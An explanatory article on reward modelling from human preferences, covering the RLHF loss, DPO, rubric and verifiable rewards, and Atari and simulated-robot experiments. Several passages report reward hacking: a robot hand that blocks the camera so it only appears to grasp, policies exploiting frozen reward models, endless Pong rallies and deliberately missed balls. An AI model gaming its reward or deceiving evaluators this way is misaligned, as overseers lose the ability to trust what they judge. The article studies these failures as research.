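# Reward modelling from human preferences: how it works, what evaluators cannot see, and how uncertain the model should be

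## What a reward model is and how it is trained

Reward modelling is a method for training AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge examples of a system's behaviour, most often by picking the better of two. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict those judgements by scoring behaviour, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form began with video games and simulated robots, and it later became one of the standard ways to turn a language model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant that answers requests.

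An evaluator (the person whose judgements train the reward model, or a system standing in for that person) may see only part of what happened, which limits what the reward model can learn. The model also learns from a finite number of judgements, yet it produces a score for any behaviour, including behaviour unlike anything in its training data. Users would like to know whether a given score is well founded or a guess.

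### Reinforcement learning and the missing reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action, the environment changes, and the system receives a number called the reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal description, a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the environment, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The system chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. A trajectory is a sequence of steps in the environment, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards,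 r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

All of this requires a reward function. In Atari games, the score serves as one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that tasks such as answering emails, engineering software or running a business have no built-in equivalent. The goal exists only in the intentions of the user, who understands part of it only implicitly.

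Hand-written reward functions tend to go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its designers would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what they want. A person cannot reward every action by hand either, because deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

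### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues learned the reward function from a modest number of human judgements and used it in place of the person the rest of the time. Their algorithm runs three processes in parallel, each passing its output to the next.

In one, the policy plays the game or moves the simulated robot, the current reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score. The reward function keeps changing as new judgements arrive, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly and cope comparatively well with such changes.

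Meanwhile, evaluators compare short segments of recent trajectories, which the program shows them in pairs as video clips of one to two seconds. The evaluator answers that one clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that they cannot tell. An answer took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. They used clips rather than single frames because evaluators need a while just to understand a situation, and a slightly longer clip then adds little time.

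Supervised learning then refits the reward model to the collected answers. Nobody tells the model what number a given step deserves; the data record only which clip won. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

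Here σ¹ and σ² are the clips, o and a are the observations and actions in them, r̂ is the reward model, and each sum runs over the steps of one clip. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used in a similar way to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3.0 over the first clip and 2.0 over the second. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip is then e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.09 / 27.47, or 0.731. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, since it depends only on the difference between the totals.

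The reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy between such predictions and the actual answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{judged pairs}} \big( \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1 - p) \big)$$

Here p is the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip. The numbers (μ₁, μ₂) encode the evaluator's answer as (1, 0) for the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie. Comparisons marked "can't tell" are excluded from the data. Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula, assuming a 10 per cent chance that the evaluator answers at random, which turns 0.731 into 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. The losses for the example are as follows.

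| Evaluator's answer | Loss, plain formula | Loss with the 10% allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| Second clip is better | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| Equally good | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| Can't tell | none (pair discarded) | none (pair discarded) |

An answer in favour of the first clip slightly widens the gap between the two totals, an answer for the second narrows or reverses it, and a tie pulls the totals together. The allowance for slips hardly matters here, but it matters when the model's prediction is very confident. With a gap of 10 between the totals, an answer for the lower-scoring clip adds about 10 to the loss under the plain formula and about 3 under the adjusted one, and roughly 3 is the most it can add however wide the gap grows. People make some slips at a constant rate, even on easy pairs, and this limit stops a single slip from distorting the whole model.

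Because the formula uses only differences in total reward, the comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point. When two clips have the same length, adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before using them to train the policy.

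They also trained an ensemble of reward models for the same task, three by default. They trained each one on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, and held back 1/e of the data (about 37 per cent) to check for overfitting. To get the policy's reward, they normalised each model's output separately and averaged the results.

Disagreement within the ensemble also determines which clips people judge. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, computes every member's prediction for each, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three members predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a human answer will correct at least one of them. If all three predict 0.5, the pair ranks last, although the average prediction is the same. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to picking the most informative question, and on some tasks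 it did worse than picking at random.

The loop starts with evaluators comparing clips from an untrained policy that moves at random. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. Evaluators then make comparisons less often but do not stop, because an improving policy keeps reaching situations that the earlier clips did not cover. When the experimenters collected all comparisons at the start instead, the policies sometimes learned bizarre behaviour.

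### Rewards from demonstrations

Demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, are an older source of information about what people want. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of using them. Behavioural cloning trains the policy directly to choose the action that the person chose in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour, then uses it to train the policy with reinforcement learning. This makes it reward modelling from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

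The inference has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and so "explains" every demonstration perfectly, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe. Their remedy begins by describing each path by a list of features. For taxi routes in Pittsburgh they used 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The reward of a path ζ is a weighted sum of its features, θᵀf_ζ. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, and among these Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, the one that commits itself to nothing beyond what the data require. It has the form

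$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over all paths, so that the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e. Fitting the weights means making the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. At each update the change in θ follows the difference between the feature counts in the data and those that the model expects: if the drivers cover more motorway miles than predicted, the weight on motorways goes up.

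When only two paths are available, this formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model's. A demonstration can be seen as a choice among everything the person might have done, just as a comparison is a choice between two clips. If three paths are worth 3.0, 2.0 and 2.0, the best has a probability of 0.576, compared with 0.731 if only one of the others were available.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records of 25 drivers covering over 100,000 miles. On trips not used in training, the model's most probable route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. The improvement is modest, and it does not show that the fitted weights are correct, because several different sets of weights could predict equally well.

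The formula applies cleanly when each action has only one possible result. In a random environment, the entropy of a trajectory also includes randomness from events that the person does not control. For such cases, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the choice of actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the exponential form for cases in which no single reward function clearly beats the alternatives.

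Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Nobody can easily steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's through a backflip, but most people can recognise a backflip. Leike and colleagues add that demonstrations usually have to come from experts, whereas non-experts can often give feedback, and that even a perfect imitator only performs as well as the person it imitates. They also doubt that people convey their wishes by acting them out. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning will ask for it rather than make it for several days while a robot watches. Where demonstrations exist, developers can combine them with comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues (2018), whose work Zhang and colleagues describe, pre-trained the policy on human play and then added the human trajectories to the comparison data, always marked as preferred.

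### Separating what from how

Leike and colleagues turned the technique into a research programme for what they call the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave as the user intends. They split the problem into learning what to achieve, through reward modelling, and learning how to achieve it, through reinforcement learning.

This split has several practical benefits. The user does not have to comment on every action. Engineers can swap in a stronger learning algorithm without changing the reward model setup. When a system misbehaves, they can test the reward model against the user's feedback to find out whether the fault lies in the objective or the policy. The user also doesn't have to solve the credit assignment problem, because they judge the result and the algorithm works out which of many earlier moves led to it.

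One of the programme's two assumptions is that a system can learn user intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most humans manage to learn what other people want, and that machine learning has mastered other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples without any definition. They also give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Some set of histories (sequences of actions and observations) corresponds to aligned behaviour. If that set is not empty, a reward function that gives reward exactly when the agent's history belongs to it makes aligned behaviour optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether a network of realistic size could learn such a function from a realistic amount of feedback. The proof also assumes that a history contains enough information to tell good behaviour from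 bad.

The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. Complexity theory offers an analogy. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that such gaps are real and common. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging whether "yes" is the right answer requires answering the question. They think evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than finding it.

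However, the analogy favours the assumption, because someone checking the round trip can see the whole trip. An evaluator who watches a short clip or reads a final report may lack facts needed to judge the work, and judging carefully does not make up for that. For tasks that people cannot judge unaided, Leike and colleagues propose that already trained agents assist the evaluator, which they call recursive reward modelling. They say the whole approach might fail, and they set aside the question of whose preferences the system should follow.

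### From clips to answers

The move to language models changed surprisingly little. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good examples of the task. They then sample two answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model r(x, y) that gives one score to the whole answer y to prompt x. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. The sum over steps disappears, and the loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l becomes

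$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ now stands for the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Scores of 3.0 and 2.0 give 0.731 once more. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, still takes this loss as the standard one. Developers use the resulting score in reinforcement learning, with algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, or in best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

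In the reinforcement learning stage the policy π maximises the score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The reward model was trained on answers generated by the starting model and is accurate only on similar answers. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to those, and also keeps them varied.

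Rafailov and colleagues exploited the fact that this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

It has the same exponential shape as the maximum-entropy formula for taxi routes, weighted here by the starting model. The term Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and far too expensive to estimate. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and put that into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

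$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on this loss, pair by pair, without reinforcement learning or sampling new answers during training. The implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, their relative probability has shifted by a factor of four. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139, and the predicted preference is 0.535. Reaching 0.731 would take a shift by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a shift this large, because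 the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward this way loses nothing essential. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and under mild assumptions every family of such functions contains one in the DPO form. DPO therefore makes the same assumptions about evaluators as an explicit reward model does, and a systematic error in their judgements ends up in the implicit reward as well. Because one network now holds both the objective and the behaviour, DPO loses the separation that Leike and colleagues valued. The usual version also loses the steady supply of fresh comparisons, since it works from a fixed set.

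### What supplies the reward now

By 2026, reward models that output a single number were used alongside other signals, partly because these models had known weaknesses. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which traces such models back to InstructGPT in 2022, cites evidence that they are brittle predictors of how good a policy trained on them will be. *C2* (2026) adds that they are sensitive to superficial features and generalise poorly outside their domain.

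For mathematics and code, developers can often replace a learned reward with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs a set of tests. Reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard stage of post-training (the training that follows general pre-training), according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). In that study, training NVIDIA's model on one set of expert-built software tasks without a KL penalty raised its score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9 to 92.1 per cent. Someone still has to decide what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer may care about style, consistency or length as well as correctness, and that checking answers does not determine how much each should count.

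Open-ended requests have no answer key, so many developers now write rubrics for them or have a model do so. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a language model acting as judge decides whether the answer meets each one. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the score is the weighted share of criteria met, Σw_k a_k / Σw_k, where a_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 4/6, or 0.67. People can read and dispute a rubric, which is hard to do with a neural network's parameters. The score still depends on the quality of the judge, however, and a rubric may be incomplete or misleading. *C2* addresses this second risk by training the judge to reject bad rubrics.

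Large systems mix these signals. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, a rubric judge for research reports, and a generative reward model for other tasks that no program can check. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its evaluation as text. This one compares each response with a fixed reference, and it learns from pairwise preference data with a loss like the Bradley-Terry loss of older scalar reward models.

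*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training without scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, its developers use rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy network serves as that reward model, and training improves its ability to generate and judge responses together. The developers report robust scoring from a minimal set of human annotations. One worry is that the judge will share the policy's blind spots, since they are the same network. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) relies even less on human labels. Several frontier models grade each response, and the median of their grades becomes the training target for the judge.

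The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards beat using either alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off: preference-based reward models apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. Where a program can't check the outcome, a person or a model still has to judge it, and that evaluator is increasingly a language model.

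### Partial views and two kinds of uncertainty

The state is the actual condition of the environment, and an observation is what a given party sees of it. Partial observability means that different states can look the same to that party. It can affect the policy, which acts on its observations; the reward model, which scores only its input; and the evaluator, who judges only what the clip or transcript shows.

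The reward model and the evaluator can receive different information in the same experiment. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari games, the reward model received four stacked frames at a time, while the evaluator watched a 1.7-second clip. In the robot simulator, the standard rewards included a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The experimenters removed this penalty because evaluators cannot see torques. They also instructed evaluators in writing to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and expected many "can't tell" answers for a pendulum that had swung off the side of the screen. The "can't tell" option helps only when evaluators know that something is missing.

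Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more of the right data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or disagreement in the judgements themselves, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. If ensemble members predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the same pair of clips, their disagreement suggests epistemic uncertainty. If they all predict 0.5 because evaluators split evenly over such pairs, that suggests aleatoric uncertainty. A blind spot that all evaluators share may show up as neither, because their answers agree and the ensemble members trained on those answers can agree too. More answers from evaluators with the same blind spot only make the reward model more confident.

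## Experiments in games and simulated robots

Games and physics simulators let researchers test reward modelling against a known answer. The simulator computes a true score, which the researchers hide from the system during training and use afterwards to check the result. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested reward modelling on nine Atari games and added demonstrations. The systems are small by today's standards, but this kind of check is rarely possible on open-ended tasks, because most of them have no true score.

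### Training without the score

Atari games display the score on the screen, where a reward model could learn to read it, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black rectangle. They also blanked out the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, which gives the policy information about the task even without a reward. The experimenters removed these signals too, so that the policy had to learn from the comparisons that falling or dying was bad.

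The experiments used both human and synthetic evaluators. The humans were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, which took 30 minutes to five hours per experiment. The synthetic evaluator was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Because it makes no mistakes and misses nothing that affects the true reward, human error cannot be the reason a policy does badly when trained on its answers.

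On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward later. However, training on learned rewards was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers clearly did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks.

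The Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, gave mixed results. With 3,300 synthetic answers, the policies for BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Those for Seaquest and Qbert learned more slowly but eventually came close to it, and those for Space Invaders and Breakout never reached it. Human answers mostly did as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, possibly because of mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that bunched the answers around a few situations. In Enduro, human answers did better than synthetic ones. A policy that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and their policy beat the one the same algorithm trained on the real score.

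A true score does not show which part of the system caused a good or bad result. Ibarz and colleagues repeated six of the games without demonstrations, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm, DQN, which estimates the value of each action. They reached about 1,600 points in Enduro, where the 2017 algorithm had scored 0 with synthetic answers. In BeamRider they reached 3,000, compared with 10,000 in the earlier work. The methods for learning the reward were similar, so much of the difference probably comes from the algorithm used to train the policy.

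In all these experiments, evaluators judged only a small fraction of the policy's behaviour. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55 per cent. One version of the paper's abstract gives the share as less than 1 per cent, and the conference version gives it as about 0.1 per cent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of answers further would save little.

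### Behaviour that has no score

Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took one person less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time.

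For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick:

$$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

The hand-written reward function multiplies the robot's backward rotation speed by a factor that grows with its height, the effort of its joints in the direction they are moving, and its backward speed. This also produced a backflip, but OpenAI describes it as much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. The developers based that judgement on two videos, since there is no score for elegance.

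In two further demonstrations, the researchers used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to train a car in Enduro to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them. The driving policy succeeded for much of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted it. The researchers gave all this feedback themselves, so these cases show that people who know the system well can specify a new goal quickly, but are weaker evidence of how non-experts would do.

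### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see what it contributes. In one, the reward model learned from the exact total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari, where the experimenters reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better. Clips also worked better than single frames on the robot tasks, and longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per frame.

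The timing of feedback mattered a great deal. When all comparisons came from the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the same work, explain that the policy continues to reach new situations after feedback stops, and the reward model has to estimate their value. Some estimates are too high, and training steers the policy towards those situations.

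A small error in the reward model can make an endless rally look better than winning points. If winning a point is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the reward model overrates a steady rally by 0.05 per step, then an endless rally has a predicted return of 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. Winning a point immediately and then another every hundred steps is worth only about 1.6. An error that would hardly change the predicted preference between two short clips can therefore change which policy has the highest predicted return over a whole game.

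Ensemble disagreement proved an unreliable way to choose queries. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues listed the choice of queries as an important research challenge.

*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), an Oxford master's thesis, tested seven possible explanations. In CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, choosing pairs by any of four uncertainty measures did no better than choosing at random. The task needs only about 30 answers, and Clarke argues that uncertainty estimates are still poor at that stage. Picking the ten most uncertain pairs at once did worse than picking one, retraining, and picking the next, because answers about the top ten may all give much the same information. Christiano and colleagues had collected their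 first 500 Atari comparisons in one batch.

Uncertainty did help in a small grid with a goal square and a lava square. About 95 per cent of clips from a random policy there had no net reward, and only about 1 per cent had a positive one. Choosing clips by disagreement found the rare informative ones more often than random selection did, although this result comes from three runs per condition. Clarke concludes that the technique helps when a task needs many answers and the policy produces informative clips often enough for some to appear among the candidates. In Enduro, no selection rule can pick a clip of the policy passing a car if it has never passed one.

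### What the evaluators could see

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used a "true" reward that left out the standard penalty for large torques. Evaluators cannot see torques, so two robots may look much the same on video even when one strains its joints far more. Omitting the penalty was sensible, but it made the test easier, since the reward that the policies nearly matched already excluded the part evaluators could not judge. The experiments did not test whether comparisons could teach the robots to move gently.

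In the games, the main limit was that contractors lacked context. The instructions told them to ignore how the player had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left, and to treat a clip that began after the player had died as average play. Such rules make answers more consistent because everyone assumes the same thing about what happened off screen, but they do not supply the missing information.

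Qbert, in which the player changes the colour of tiles by jumping on them, was the clearest failure. With human feedback, the policy never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate. Ibarz and colleagues later found that, over 25 steps, a reward model trained on human answers did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two, while a model trained on synthetic answers did. Over 1,000 steps both models tracked the true score well, so the lost detail did little harm in this game.

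In a more worrying case from OpenAI's 2017 post, a policy meant to make a robot hand grasp an object instead learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators saw a flat image and could not judge depth, so they approved of what looked like a grasp. The reward model learned to predict their approval, and reinforcement learning favoured the easier way to produce the same image. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a guide to depth.

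The post gives no numbers, so the case shows that this failure can occur but not how often. Further comparisons from the same camera would have contained the same mistake. To fix it, someone had to notice that the grasp was false and then change what the evaluators saw.

### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to solve two other problems. A policy that explores at random produces little worth comparing, and comparisons carry only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work. They therefore began with recordings of an expert game tester, between three and nine episodes per game. Training then went through these steps:

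1. The policy learns to imitate the recordings and plays the game.
2. An evaluator compares 500 pairs of clips from that play, and the first reward model learns from the answers.
3. The policy trains on the recordings again, now with rewards from the reward model.
4. For 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, the policy trains in the game, the evaluator compares new clips, and the reward model learns from all answers so far.

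The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons. In some runs the program added another 1,000 by pairing clips of the policy's early play with clips of the expert and automatically marking the expert's clip as better.

The table gives average scores for the runs that used these automatic labels from a synthetic evaluator. The last column gives scores for the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the game's real score, also with demonstrations.

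| Game | Expert tester | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

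Training on the learned reward worked better than training on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other games, sometimes by a wide margin. Ibarz and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven because the evaluator judged less than 1 per cent of the steps, while the true reward covered all of them. By their count, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and was superhuman in Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the player must explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

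In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy never learned to surface for air. One reason was that removing episode endings left only a small penalty for running out of air. Another was that comparisons record which clip is better but not by how much, a weakness that remains even when the evaluator is perfect. A synthetic evaluator gives the same answer for rewards of 10 and 11 as for rewards of 10 and 100, and the reward model can learn the difference only if it is also trained on clips with rewards in between. Bringing divers to the surface earned far more than shooting enemies, but the comparisons did not capture this difference accurately.

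Human answers led to clearly worse play than synthetic ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and to better play only in BeamRider. Some of this was due to random mistakes. Contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs, which mattered little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest came from people trying to teach what they thought was good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the score does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Without the game score for comparison, it would have been hard to tell whether the learning algorithm or the human feedback was at fault.

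### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it so that it received no further feedback, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy never did significantly better than the original, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. In these three games, the reward model's predicted return rose dramatically during training while the actual score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour to which the model wrongly gave high reward.

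Human error is an unlikely explanation. Each experiment with human evaluators had only one run, so a result chosen as the best of several runs must have used synthetic answers, which always agree with the true reward. The errors arose when the reward models generalised from a few thousand correct comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues note that the models were less accurate over short intervals than over long ones, which a policy could exploit in games where it can benefit from badly timed rewards.

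Exploitation of this kind was only temporary when feedback continued during training. The score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but evaluators soon saw clips of the new behaviour and marked it down, which corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that continued human feedback effectively prevents the problem in Atari games. That works only if the bad behaviour looks bad in a clip, as it does when a player stands still. Evaluators would have continued to approve the false grasp.

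McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a study, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, to the freezing test. They argue that researchers usually judge a reward model by the policy trained alongside it, and that a good policy does not prove that the reward model is good. The policy may have learned from a series of changing reward models, the last of which could not train a new policy to do the same. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a new system, though it hardly matters to someone who needs only the original policy.

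McKinney and colleagues' main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 2,000 synthetic comparisons. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of feedback, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each. Training the first policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse. With the longest training, almost all the clips showed good running. The researchers suggest that the reward model therefore learned to make fine distinctions among good runs and had little basis for guiding a robot that could not yet run.

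A second experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy spent most of its time there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room. As a result, single reward models sometimes mistakenly assigned high rewards to squares in the outer room. Some new policies trained with a single reward model did much better than the first, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the new policies were trained with the average of five reward models, they all did at least as well as the first.

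Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes. If five models make independent errors of equal spread, the error of their average has about 45 per cent (1/√5) of that spread. Extreme values therefore become rarer, and the best-looking square is less likely to be a mistake. If all five models make the same mistake, averaging does not remove it. Leike and colleagues had noted that such errors can be large because common neural networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the predicted reward grows without limit for extreme inputs.

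The evidence from 2023 is limited because the true rewards were simple and longer training did no comparable harm in a small one-room grid. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the failures in HalfCheetah and Atari have the same cause. They recommend retraining as a regular test of reward models and do not claim that ensembles will solve the problem at a larger scale.

### From short clips to long tasks

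Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model to show what happens when developers depart from their method. The usual practice for language models is now much closer to this frozen condition, because developers fit the reward model before they optimise the policy. Their KL penalty, however, adds a restraint that the game experiments did not have. McKinney and colleagues point to early signs of the same weakness in language models, including a report that a reward model predicted human preferences less accurately for answers it scored highly. Later experiments traced how the gap between the reward model's scores and human preferences grows as optimisation continues.

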